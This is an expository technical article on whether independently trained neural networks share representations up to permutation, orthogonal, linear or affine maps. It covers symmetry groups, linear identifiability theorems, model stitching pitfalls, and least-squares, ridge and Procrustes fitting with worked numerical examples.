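# Are Independently Trained Neural Networks Compatible up to a Learned Linear Map?

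## What compatibility between two networks means

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many simple numerical steps, whose settings come from training on examples. Along the way it computes long lists of numbers. Two networks that do the same job equally well usually compute quite different lists for the same input, so one cannot directly use the other's. The networks may extract different things from their inputs, or they may extract the same things and represent them in different coordinates. In the second case, a fixed translation, perhaps multiplication by a single matrix, would remove most of the difference.

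The question matters for communication between models and for security. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) deals with software agents that are built from different language models and pass each other their internal states instead of text, which requires aligning those states first. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has a stolen database of vectors computed from private documents and wants to translate them into the vectors of a model the attacker can run.

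### Layers, representations and ancestry

A network consists of layers, each of which takes a vector (a list of numbers) from the layer before and returns a new one. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the result is the activation of one neuron. The representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of all that layer's activations for the input. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, stack these vectors into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, and most methods for comparing networks start from two such matrices. A vector is usually called an embedding when it is a model's final output or the vector with which a language model starts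 processing a token (a word or piece of a word).

Training normally begins with random initialization, in which the program draws all the weights at random. The program then adjusts them in small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Fine-tuning instead begins from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a previously trained network's weights, and continues training on new data. Two networks have shared ancestry if they descend from the same starting weights or the same pretrained checkpoint. They are independently trained if they began from different random weights and have no checkpoint in common. Because this definition concerns only weights, two language models from rival companies may count as independently trained even if they were trained on much of the same web text.

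Shared ancestry is very common among published models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and links fine-tuned models to their parents in family trees.

### Why two training runs end in different coordinates

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) rules out plugging one network's representation directly into another, because this fails even when the two networks are identical except for the order of their neurons. For example, if a layer's two neurons have activations 3 and 1 for some input, and the next layer gives them weights 2 and 5, the weighted sum is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. Swapping the neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the activations to 1 and 3 and the outgoing weights to 5 and 2, so the sum is still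 11. The network's output is also unchanged on every other input. But if the upper part of the reordered network receives the original network's vector (3, 1), the sum is 3 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 17.

A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and training is equally likely to produce any of them. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) proves this for networks trained by gradient descent. Suppose two runs start from the same weights, except that the second has its neurons reordered. If both runs use the same batches of data, the first step changes their weights by the same amounts, reordered in the same way. The new weights therefore still differ only in order, and the same holds after every later step. Random initialization draws the weights of a layer independently from one distribution, so the reordered start is exactly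 as probable as the original. Every order of the trained neurons is therefore equally likely.

Reordering is the simplest of these symmetries. With ReLU, one can also double a neuron's incoming weights and its constant, and halve its outgoing weights, without changing the output. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, allow more symmetries. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes how, once the normalization steps are in a suitable form, one can rotate this whole stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the function the network computes.

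Two real training runs may differ by more than an exact symmetry. They may see the data in a different order and reach substantively different solutions. In *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, Moschella (2024) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, several times on images of handwritten digits. The middle layer had only two neurons, so each image became a point in the plane. The points landed in different places each time, but the distances between them stayed about the same, so the layouts differed roughly by a rotation or reflection. Moschella cautions that this resemblance covers only the region the data occupy. A translation that works for digits may therefore fail for inputs unlike any digit.

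Compatibility between two networks can't be inferred from their behaviour. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and ask how the representation can change while the function stays fixed. Apart from reordering, the possible changes are adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or undoing one of these. For example, adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero changes the distances between representations but not the output. With enough such changes, two networks that compute exactly the same function can have almost unrelated patterns of similarity between inputs. Networks that compute different functions can also have very similar patterns.

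### A ladder of maps

The source is the network that supplies a representation, and the receiver is the network that has to use it. For an input *x*, the source produces the vector *a*(*x*), and the receiver would have produced *b*(*x*). The question is whether a single map *T*, fixed for all inputs, can make *T*(*a*(*x*)) a working substitute for *b*(*x*), including on inputs not used to choose *T*. The answer depends on which maps are allowed. The table lists the usual candidates from most rigid to most flexible. The last column gives the number of adjustable parameters when both vectors have 768 entries, a common size for text embeddings.

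| Map | What it does to a vector | What it always preserves | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | Everything | 0 |
| Permutation | Reorders the entries | The set of entries; lengths, distances and angles | None, only a choice of order |
| Orthogonal | Rotates or reflects | Lengths, distances and angles | 294,528 |
| Linear | Multiplies by any matrix | Sums and multiples of vectors | 589,824 |
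| Affine | Multiplies by any matrix, then adds a constant vector | Weighted averages of vectors | 590,592 |
| Small nonlinear network | Can bend and fold the space | Nothing in particular | Depends on its size |

Each kind of map includes the kinds above it as special cases, though the nonlinear network may only approximate them. Two networks that match under a permutation therefore also match under a linear map, but the reverse need not be true. Klabunde and colleagues nest the middle rows in the same way and add uniform scaling, which multiplies every vector by the same positive number and which people often combine with a rotation. Their definitions also require the map to be invertible. A translator doesn't have to be invertible, and its matrix isn't even square when the two networks have layers of different widths.

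The top row is raw compatibility, where the receiver can use the source's vectors unchanged. Jha and colleagues use this case, *T*(*x*) = *x*, as the baseline for judging a translator. The natural justification for the linear row is that if an invertible matrix has transformed a representation, the next layer can absorb the inverse into its weights and leave the output unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) explain this argument in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, but dispute the conclusion that linear differences never matter, because training is sensitive to stretching. Gradient descent first learns the directions in which the data vary most, so the relative size of directions carries information that a rotation would keep but an arbitrary matrix would discard.

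### When a match is empty

A sufficiently flexible map can make unrelated networks pass a compatibility test, because the map can learn the task itself. Suppose the source is an untrained network with random weights. It scrambles a photograph, but much of the picture may still be recoverable. A large nonlinear network placed between source and receiver could learn to recognise the objects from the scrambled version and output a vector that leads the receiver to the right answer. The pair would then pass the test although the source had learned nothing.

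Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They study a related practice, in which researchers match a network to a hypothesised algorithm instead of to a second network. This means looking for a map under which replacing part of the network's internal state changes its output just as the algorithm predicts. If the map is unrestricted, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, chiefly that different inputs produce different activations. In one experiment, the maps reached a perfect score on language models with random weights, even though such models cannot do the task, which was to identify which of two people named in a sentence is the recipient.

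*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to show that a fixed map cannot add information that the source's representation lacks. This limit does little to rule out a successful map from the untrained source, whose vectors may retain most of the input. But it does mean that two networks can be compatible in one direction and not the other. A source that registers both shape and colour might serve a receiver that needs only shape, but no map would work in reverse if the second network has discarded colour. Showing that two representations are equivalent for a task therefore requires two successful maps, one in each direction.

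Restricting the map to a matrix helps a great deal, but a matrix can still fit unrelated representations. Take 500 sentences and a source with 768 neurons. If the 500 source vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some matrix maps them exactly onto any 500 target vectors, even random noise. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity score that ignores invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between any two such representations when the layer is at least as wide as the number of examples. Researchers can avoid this problem by fitting the map on many more examples than there are neurons and testing it on inputs that were not used in the fit. Even then, a linear map can mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026), which concerns matches between networks and algorithms, reports linear maps that combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable that the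 researchers were looking for.

Bansal and colleagues summarize the principle as "stitching is not learning". They keep the map simple and add a control in which the source is an untrained network. If the untrained source does as well as the trained one, the performance comes from fitting the map rather than from what the source learned.

### Three standards of success

A report that a translation "works" may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the mapped vectors are close to the receiver's own vectors for the same inputs. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, averaged over many inputs. It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

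Another standard is whether the mapped vector identifies the correct text among others. To test this, one sorts the receiver's vectors for *n* different texts by their closeness to the mapped vector and notes the position of the correct text. Jha and colleagues define two scores this way. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct text comes first. Mean rank is the correct text's average position, which is 1 for a perfect translator and about *n*/2 for random guessing. This is the natural standard for search, and a map can fail it completely while scoring well on closeness. Suppose that all of the receiver's vectors point in roughly the same direction, with small differences. An affine map that always returns the average vector would then get a high cosine similarity, but it could not distinguish one text from another.

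The third standard, functional compatibility, is met when the receiver can still do its task using the mapped vectors. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) defines it as one model's ability to use another's representations while maintaining a property of interest, such as classification accuracy. The usual test, called stitching, connects the source's lower layers to the receiver's upper layers through the fitted map.

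A receiver can pass this test on vectors that are far from the right ones. For example, if the receiver has a neuron with zero outgoing weights and the source has no counterpart to it, the mapped vector may be badly wrong in that entry without affecting the output. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) warns of a more troubling case, in which a map fitted only for task performance produces vectors quite unlike any that the receiver normally handles, and the receiver still performs well on them. Such a score shows that the map can get good answers from the receiver, but not that the two networks represent inputs alike. Conversely, a small error in the mapped vector can ruin the output if it falls in a direction to which the receiver's next layer gives a large weight.

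### Snowflakes, Anna Karenina and the role of ancestry

Bansal and colleagues named two extreme views of what training does. In the "snowflakes" view, networks that start from different random weights, or have different architectures or objectives, end up with completely incompatible internals, even if they all perform well. In the "Anna Karenina" view, all successful networks arrive at roughly the same representations, as happy families are all alike in the opening line of Tolstoy's novel. If the second view is right, it should be possible to put the lower layers of one good network under the upper layers of another with little loss in performance. And if the network supplying the lower layers is the better of the two, because it had more data or longer training, the combination should beat the network that supplied the upper layers.

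Both pictures are exaggerated, as their inventors say, and neither has a definite meaning until we specify which maps between networks are allowed. If only the identity map is allowed, almost every network is a snowflake, and even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons count as different. Allowing any map at all makes every network alike, including untrained ones. The disagreement is about the kinds of map between these extremes.

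Later versions of the Anna Karenina picture differ in strength. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that models with different architectures and objectives are converging, but that this convergence may be limited because different sensors and views may capture different information. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for networks with the same objective and the same type of data. They conjecture that one can learn a translation between such networks without paired data, meaning representations of the same inputs from both networks. The conjecture does not require the translation to be linear.

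*Beyond tokens* (2026), a framework for communication between language models through internal states, sorts pairs of models by how much alignment they need, which depends on their shared ancestry. Two copies of the same model need none. Two fine-tuned versions of one model have similar but not identical representations, so some methods add a learned projection between them. Unrelated models, such as Llama and Qwen, need a learned translator.

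That ordering could mean that networks must share ancestry to be compatible. On this reading, networks from different random starts organise information differently, and a translator between them succeeds only to the extent that it is powerful enough to redo the networks' computation. The ordering could also mean that shared ancestry just makes translation easier. Related networks would then start with nearly the same coordinates, while unrelated ones would need a simple map, which takes some paired data and computation to fit.

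Both readings predict that networks with a common ancestor are easier to connect, so evidence from such networks cannot distinguish the two. That takes a pair of independently trained networks, ample paired data, and a map too simple to learn the task. If the receiving network still works when connected this way, compatible representations do not require a common ancestor. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks is known to fail, but plain averaging applies no map, so a common ancestor could be necessary for averaging unmodified weights and still be unnecessary for exchanging representations.

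## Choosing the kind of map to look for

Anyone fitting a map between two networks must first decide how flexible the map should be. One can sometimes prove how much two networks with the same outputs can differ internally, which helps with this choice. The map should be flexible enough to undo those differences, and ideally no more flexible than that.

### The symmetries of a layer

For some invertible matrices *A*, applying *A* just before the activation function (a simple nonlinear step such as ReLU) has the same effect as applying another invertible matrix *B* just after it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calls the set of all such *A* the "intertwiner group". Each *A* in this group gives a symmetry of the network. If we multiply a layer's weights and biases by *A* and undo *B* in the next layer's weights,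 the network computes the same function as before, but the layer's representation is *B* times the old one.

For ReLU, the group contains only permutations combined with positive rescalings of single neurons. Matrices that mix neurons fail because ReLU discards the values of negative inputs. For example, ReLU turns both (3, −1) and (3, −2) into (3, 0). If a matrix first adds the two entries, as a 45-degree rotation does up to a constant factor, the sums are 2 and 1, and ReLU leaves them different. No *B* acting on (3, 0) could produce both.

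The group changes with the activation function. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, allows only permutations. With no activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows that the hidden representation in such purely linear networks can change while the output stays fixed. The change affects what a linear decoder can read from the hidden layer and how sensitive the network is to noise.

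These symmetries are ways in which two networks that compute the same function can differ, but there may be others. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that for every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers each have at least two neurons, there is a whole region of weight settings where the function determines the weights up to permutation and positive scaling. If a network lies in that region, any network with the same architecture that computes the same function must have hidden layers that match its own under those maps. But in some other regions extra redundancy remains, even in networks from which no neuron can be removed. The result also requires the two functions to agree on every possible input, which separate training runs never achieve.

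### A test with permutations and scalings only

Godfrey and colleagues therefore tested the narrow group on networks that had merely learned the same task. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and each network reached about 91% accuracy. For 32 pairs, they stitched one network to the other at a ReLU layer, using a map that could only reorder and rescale channels. A channel is one feature detector applied at every position in the image.

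The drop in accuracy is the average accuracy of the two original networks minus that of the combined one. It stayed below about 10 percentage points in all but one layer. When the map could be any affine map of the channels, the combined network nearly reached the original accuracy. The drop grew with depth up to the third activation layer and shrank at the last.

The map's flexibility can't easily explain why performance drops so little. For a layer with *n* channels, the map has only *n* adjustable scaling factors and a choice of channel order. Rank-one matrices, which project the whole representation onto a single line, have 2*n* − 1 adjustable numbers but did much worse. The drop may also be smaller with the best permutation than with the one Godfrey and colleagues found, because searching *n*! permutations is hard and they used an approximate method.

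The gap between the two kinds of map still shows that the neurons of one network are not simply reordered and rescaled copies of the other's. If separate training runs differed only by the symmetries of ReLU, permutations and scalings would have done as well as any matrix. Some features that a single neuron represents in one network are presumably spread over several neurons in the other, and only a map that mixes neurons can match them.

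A second experiment by Godfrey and colleagues shows that mixing neurons just before a ReLU does harm. They applied a random rotation at that point in a trained network, froze the network up to there and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much more than when they applied a random permutation with scaling. A translator avoids this problem because it acts after the ReLU, where an invertible matrix loses no information. The narrow symmetry group of ReLU is therefore no reason to forbid a translator from mixing neurons.

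### The linear identifiability theorem

At the final layer, theory makes a stronger prediction. A classifier or language model usually ends by computing a representation *f*(*x*) of the input, a vector of *M* numbers. It also stores a vector *g*(*y*) of *M* numbers for each possible output *y*, which may be a class such as "cat" or the next token of a text. The score of an output is the dot product *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*): multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

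*p*(*y*|*x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *Z*(*x*) is the sum of the exponentials over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two models of this form give the same probabilities, a single matrix turns one model's final representations into the other's. Below, *f* and *g* belong to the receiver, and *f*′ and *g*′ belong to the source.

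1. Assume that *p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*′(*y*|*x*) for every input and every output.
2. Pick a reference output *y*₀, and divide the probability of *y* by the probability of *y*₀ in each model. *Z*(*x*) cancels. Taking logarithms gives (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀))·*f*(*x*) = (*g*′(*y*) − *g*′(*y*₀))·*f*′(*x*).
3. Write down this equation for *M* different outputs *y*. Let *G* be the matrix whose rows are the *M* differences *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀), and *G*′ the same for the source. The *M* equations become *G f*(*x*) = *G*′ *f*′(*x*).
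4. If *G* and *G*′ are invertible, then *f*(*x*) = *G*⁻¹*G*′ *f*′(*x*). Call the product *A* = *G*⁻¹*G*′, so that *f*(*x*) = *A f*′(*x*).

The matrix *A* is built only from output vectors and doesn't depend on *x*, so the same matrix works for every input. Suppose, for example, that representations are two-dimensional and there are three classes, with "bird" as the reference. The receiver's difference vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and the source's are (2, 0) and (1, 1). If the source represents a photograph as (1, 2), its log-odds against "bird" are 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2 for "cat" and 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 for "dog". The receiver has the same probabilities and therefore the same log-odds, so its representation must be (2, 3). The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) makes this conversion for every photograph.

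The proof does not depend on how the networks were initialized, so the theorem applies whether or not two models share a starting point, provided that their probabilities agree. *A* need not be a rotation, because a model's output vectors can absorb any invertible matrix, just as the weights of a hidden layer can. If the output layer also adds a constant for each class, the same steps lead to an affine map. The theory therefore suggests looking for a linear or affine map between final layers, as an orthogonal map may be too strict.

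Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks follow the theorem. They used canonical correlation, a score that is 1 when two sets of vectors are linearly related and 0 when they are uncorrelated. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, the representations of two networks trained from different random starts matched almost perfectly up to a linear map. On CIFAR-10, where networks learned to pick the lower half of an image that belonged to a given upper half, the match improved with more training, more data and wider networks. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than the three earlier layers they examined, as expected if the theorem covers only the last layer.

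### Too few labels, different widths and different tokenizers

Step 4 needs an invertible *G*, so there must be at least *M* + 1 outputs, and their vectors must not all lie in a smaller subspace. GPT-2 easily meets the first requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and representations of roughly a thousand numbers. An ordinary image classifier often fails it. With ten classes there are only nine differences, so the theorem does not apply to a final representation of 512 numbers.

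*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to such cases and to models of different widths. Only the part of a representation that affects some dot product can influence the probabilities. If two models give the same probabilities, these parts have the same number of dimensions, and an invertible linear map relates them. The rest may differ in any way, including nonlinearly. For the ten-class classifier, the guarantee covers at most nine dimensions out of 512. So a linear map may reproduce the receiver's predictions but miss most of the receiver's final vector, which matters if a user wants the vector for something else, such as searching for similar images.

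Both versions of the theorem assume that the two models choose among the same outputs. Language models often don't, because each family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a linear relation could still hold for the tokens that two models share. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) found that two language models joined by an affine map work together better when their tokenizers are more similar, which fits the conjecture.

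Agreement in probabilities is an idealisation. Two models would assign the same probabilities if both fitted the same data perfectly, but models trained on different data have different targets. Marconato and colleagues point out that a perfect fit may be impossible even on the same data, because the exponential formula gives every token a nonzero probability, while some sequences of tokens never occur in real text.

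### Models that only nearly agree

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can assign nearly equal probabilities even when their representations are far from being linear transformations of each other. The theorem is therefore not a reliable guide for models whose probabilities are only nearly equal. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities, with each output weighted by its probability under one of the models.

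Their counterexample can be drawn in two dimensions. In the first model, the output vectors of several classes are equally long and point in different directions, like the spokes of a wheel. Each image's representation lies closest to the spoke of its class. The second model has the same wheel, but the classes are in a different order around it, and each image's representation has moved with its class. Lengthening all the spokes in both models makes each model almost certain of the right class, so their probabilities converge, but it doesn't move the images' representations. No matrix relates the two arrangements, because a matrix can turn, stretch or flip a wheel but cannot change which spokes are neighbours.

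When the spokes had length 3, the KL divergence between the two models was 0.89. At length 18 it was 0.0001, yet the canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. This is because KL divergence gives little weight to differences in unlikely outputs. If one model gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million for a photograph of a cat and the other gives it one in a billion, the difference adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. But the proof of the theorem uses the logarithms of the probabilities, which differ by about 6.9.

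Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in practice. They trained a network twice on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional final representation. The truck cluster was next to the car cluster in both runs, but its other neighbour was the ship cluster in one run and the horse cluster in the other. The test losses were almost the same, 1.19 and 1.18, while the canonical correlation was only 0.55.

This case is weaker evidence than the constructed one. The two networks matched in performance, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they assigned different probabilities. Having only two dimensions also makes the problem worse, because ten classes in a plane have to form a rough ring. In nine or more dimensions, an affine map can generally carry ten cluster centres to any other ten positions. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so the difficulty is harder to avoid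 for them.

Nielsen and colleagues also offer a stricter distance that does guarantee similarity. Roughly, it compares the two models' log-probabilities for each output across inputs, after rescaling them by their typical spread. It then does the same for each input across outputs and keeps the largest discrepancy. They also score the dissimilarity of the final representations from 0 to 1, allowing for linear differences. If the distance is at most ε, this score is at most 2*M*ε.

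The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2*M*). That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, so the bound was uninformative for them. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer in this distance and also had more similar representations, even where the bound was uninformative. The guarantee is probably much too pessimistic, but no one can use it to certify a real pair of large models.

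*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a related guarantee in terms of logits, the raw scores before the conversion to probabilities. The guarantee is weak when the output vectors hardly vary in some direction. It extends to the KL divergence if all probabilities stay above a fixed minimum. The wheel doesn't meet this condition because the probabilities of the wrong classes shrink towards zero.

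### Guarantees for middle layers

The linear identifiability theorem covers only the last representation, because the layers above a middle layer do much more than take a dot product. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) covers middle layers too by making an assumption about the layers above them. If those upper layers preserved all distances, the distance between two inputs in the middle layer would equal the distance between their outputs. Two networks with the same outputs would then have the same distances in the middle layer, and two sets of points with the same distances differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift.

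Real layers distort distances. Nelson and colleagues prove that if layers stretch or shrink local distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*, the match holds up to an error proportional to √(2*L* + *L*²). The square root is already 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%. Low distortion is also a demanding assumption for a classifier, because its upper layers must map very different pictures of cats to the same answer, which means shrinking some distances almost to nothing. In tests with autoencoders on handwritten digits, two training runs matched better when their upper layers distorted distances less, as predicted.

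Nelson and colleagues also compared the kinds of map directly, using pairs of networks trained separately with the same architecture and data. The table gives the average error left after applying the best map of each kind, as a fraction of the representations' overall extent. "Rigid" here means a rotation, reflection and shift with one overall scaling factor.

| Pair | Permutation | Rigid | Linear |
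|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (small language model) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing rotations. Allowing an arbitrary matrix helps less, and some of that gain comes automatically with the extra flexibility.

A small error in the vectors is not yet functional compatibility. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, connect the two. They start from kernel alignment, which compares two networks through their patterns of similarity: for each network, compute the dot products between the representations of all pairs of inputs, and then see how well the two tables of dot products agree. From a quantity of this type they derive a limit on the error of a stitched network. After taking square roots, their inequality reads:

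stitched error ≤ receiver's error + κ × *r*

Both errors are root-mean-square errors on the task. The number *r* is the root-mean-square distance between the receiver's own vectors and the best linear prediction of them from the source's vectors. It is small when the source's representation lines up with the directions in which the receiver's varies most. The constant κ limits how much the receiver's upper layers can amplify a change in their input. The bound holds because replacing the receiver's own vectors with predictions that are off by *r* changes the output by at most κ*r*, which adds at most κ*r* to the receiver's own error. For example, if the receiver's error is 0.20, *r* is 0.05 and κ is 2, the stitched network's error is at most 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30.

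The result assumes a squared-error loss, a linear map and upper layers with a finite κ. Classifiers usually use a different loss, and κ can be very large when many layers lie above the join. The inequality also works in only one direction, since a stitched network may perform well even when the two representations are poorly aligned.

Insulla and colleagues warn that if only a linear output layer lies above the join and the map is fitted to the task, the stitched network does exactly as well as the source would with its own best output layer. The map and the receiver's output layer multiply into one matrix, and training can make that matrix the best output layer for the source. Success therefore gives no information about the receiver. At the final layer one should fit the map to the receiver's vectors instead, and only then measure performance on the task.

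### Predictions by depth

The arguments give different advice for the two ends of a network.

| Argument | Final layer | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetries of the activation function (Godfrey and colleagues) | Permutation and positive scaling, if the layer ends in ReLU | The same, for two networks with one architecture |
| Equal probabilities (Roeder and colleagues) | Linear or affine map, given enough shared outputs | No prediction |
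| Equal probabilities, any width (Marconato and colleagues) | Linear map between the parts that affect the output | No prediction |
| Upper layers that nearly preserve distances (Nelson and colleagues) | Adds little to the results above | Rotation, reflection and shift, with an error that grows with the distortion |
| Kernel alignment (Insulla and colleagues) | A map fitted to the task succeeds whenever the source's features suffice | A linear map works if *r* and κ are small |

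An affine map is the natural first choice for final layers. If it fails on two models that have the same possible outputs, and there was plenty of data to fit it, the models' probabilities probably differ in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, perhaps only for unlikely outputs.

For middle layers, it makes more sense to start with the most restricted maps and move to more general ones. In a ReLU network, one can start with permutations and scalings. In the residual stream of a transformer, where rotations can be exact symmetries, an orthogonal map is a better start. The next step is an arbitrary matrix, but no theorem guarantees that it will work, and the evidence is mixed. Godfrey and colleagues joined convolutional networks with affine maps at every layer they tried, with little loss. Gorbett and Jana found that linear alignment between language models fails almost entirely in the early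 and middle layers and appears only in the last one or two.

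## Fitting a linear map and measuring the match

Fitting a linear map means running the same inputs through both networks and finding the matrix *M* that best predicts the receiver's vectors from the source's. If *A* holds the source's vectors, one row per input, and *B* holds the receiver's vectors in the same order, then *M* should make *AM* as close as possible to *B*.

### Preparing the data

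What counts as a row depends on the networks. A text-embedding model gives one vector per text, so each text is one row. For convolutional networks, *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) treats every position in an image as a separate row, so a single image supplies many rows.

Language models produce one vector per token, and different tokenizers can split the same text in different places. One solution is to pair only tokens that end at the same character. If one tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and the other splits it into "unbeliev" and "able", then "believ" pairs with "unbeliev", the two "able" tokens pair with each other, and "un" has no partner. In models that process text from left to right, paired vectors are computed from exactly the same text. If one vector per text is enough, averaging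 each model's vectors over all the tokens is simpler.

Some inputs have to be set aside for testing before the map is fitted. With language models, these should be whole documents, because nearby tokens in a document have similar vectors, and splitting them between fitting and testing would make the test too easy.

The next step is to centre *A* and *B* by subtracting each column's average over the training inputs. Adding the receiver's average back after the multiplication makes the map affine. Klabunde and colleagues list two common ways of scaling, which are to divide each matrix by its overall size or to divide each vector by its length. The second method discards the vectors' lengths, which the receiver may need. Centring and scaling matter most for orthogonal maps, which can neither shift nor rescale the data.

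An orthogonal map also needs vectors with the same number of dimensions. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) padded the smaller vectors with zeros, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. They fitted orthogonal maps between seven text-embedding models and found that performance stopped improving after about 10,000 paired texts.

### Formulas for the matrix

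Write ‖*X*‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix *X*. Least squares makes ‖*AM* − *B*‖² as small as possible, and the solution is

*M* = (*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*B*

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. (If the inverse doesn't exist, the pseudoinverse of *A* times *B* gives a solution.) This is a good choice when there are many more rows than source neurons.

With fewer rows, least squares tends to fit noise. Most representations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the formula divides by the variation in each direction, so a little noise in a weak direction can produce very large entries in *M*. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖*M*‖² for large entries:

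*M* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*B*

where *I* is the identity matrix. In a direction where the source's squared values add up to *s*, ridge multiplies the least-squares answer by *s*/(*s* + λ). With λ = 10, it keeps 99% of the answer where *s* is 1,000 but only 9% where *s* is 1. The usual way to choose λ is to try several values on a part of the training data that the fit did not use.

Finding the best orthogonal map *Q* is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. A rotation doesn't change the size of *A*, so the error expands to

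‖*AQ* − *B*‖² = ‖*A*‖² + ‖*B*‖² − 2 tr(*Q*ᵀ*A*ᵀ*B*)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on *Q*. To make it as large as possible, compute the singular value decomposition *A*ᵀ*B* = *USV*ᵀ, which splits a matrix into an orthogonal map, a stretch along the axes and another orthogonal map. The answer is *Q* = *UV*ᵀ, the same product without the stretch. To allow one overall scaling factor as well, multiply *Q* by the sum of the diagonal entries of *S* divided by ‖*A*‖².

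A reduced-rank map passes activations through a bottleneck of *k* dimensions. It can be computed from the least-squares *M* by taking the singular value decomposition of *AM*, keeping the first *k* columns of its *V* as *V*ₖ, and replacing *M* with *MV*ₖ*V*ₖᵀ. This shows how many independent directions the match needs, and it reduces the number of parameters. Between two layers of 4,096 neurons, a full matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a map of rank 64 needs about 524,000 numbers. The bottleneck keeps the directions with the most predicted variance, but Csiszárik and colleagues found that a direction's variance does not reliably indicate how much information it carries.

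All four formulas fit the receiver's vectors. One can also train the map on the receiver's task, which often gives better task performance.

### A worked example

This example uses three inputs with two-dimensional vectors and omits the centring to keep the numbers simple. The rows of *A* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The true map has rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0), so it rotates each vector by a quarter turn and then doubles its second coordinate. The rows of *B* are therefore (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (−1, 2).

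*A*ᵀ*A* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and *A*ᵀ*B* has rows (−1, 4) and (−2, 2). Multiplying the inverse of *A*ᵀ*A* by *A*ᵀ*B* recovers the true map exactly.

The entries of *S* for this *A*ᵀ*B* add up to √37, or about 6.08. Since ‖*A*‖² = 4 and ‖*B*‖² = 10, the smallest possible error for an orthogonal map is 4 + 10 − 2 × 6.08, or about 1.83. The table compares this error with those of the other fits.

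| Map | Rows of the fitted matrix | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0, 2) and (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Orthogonal with one scaling factor | (0.25, 1.5) and (−1.5, 0.25) | 0.75 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (−0.13, 1.25) and (−0.63, 0.25) | 1.09 |
| Rank one | (−0.55, 1.83) and (−0.08, 0.28) | 1.39 |
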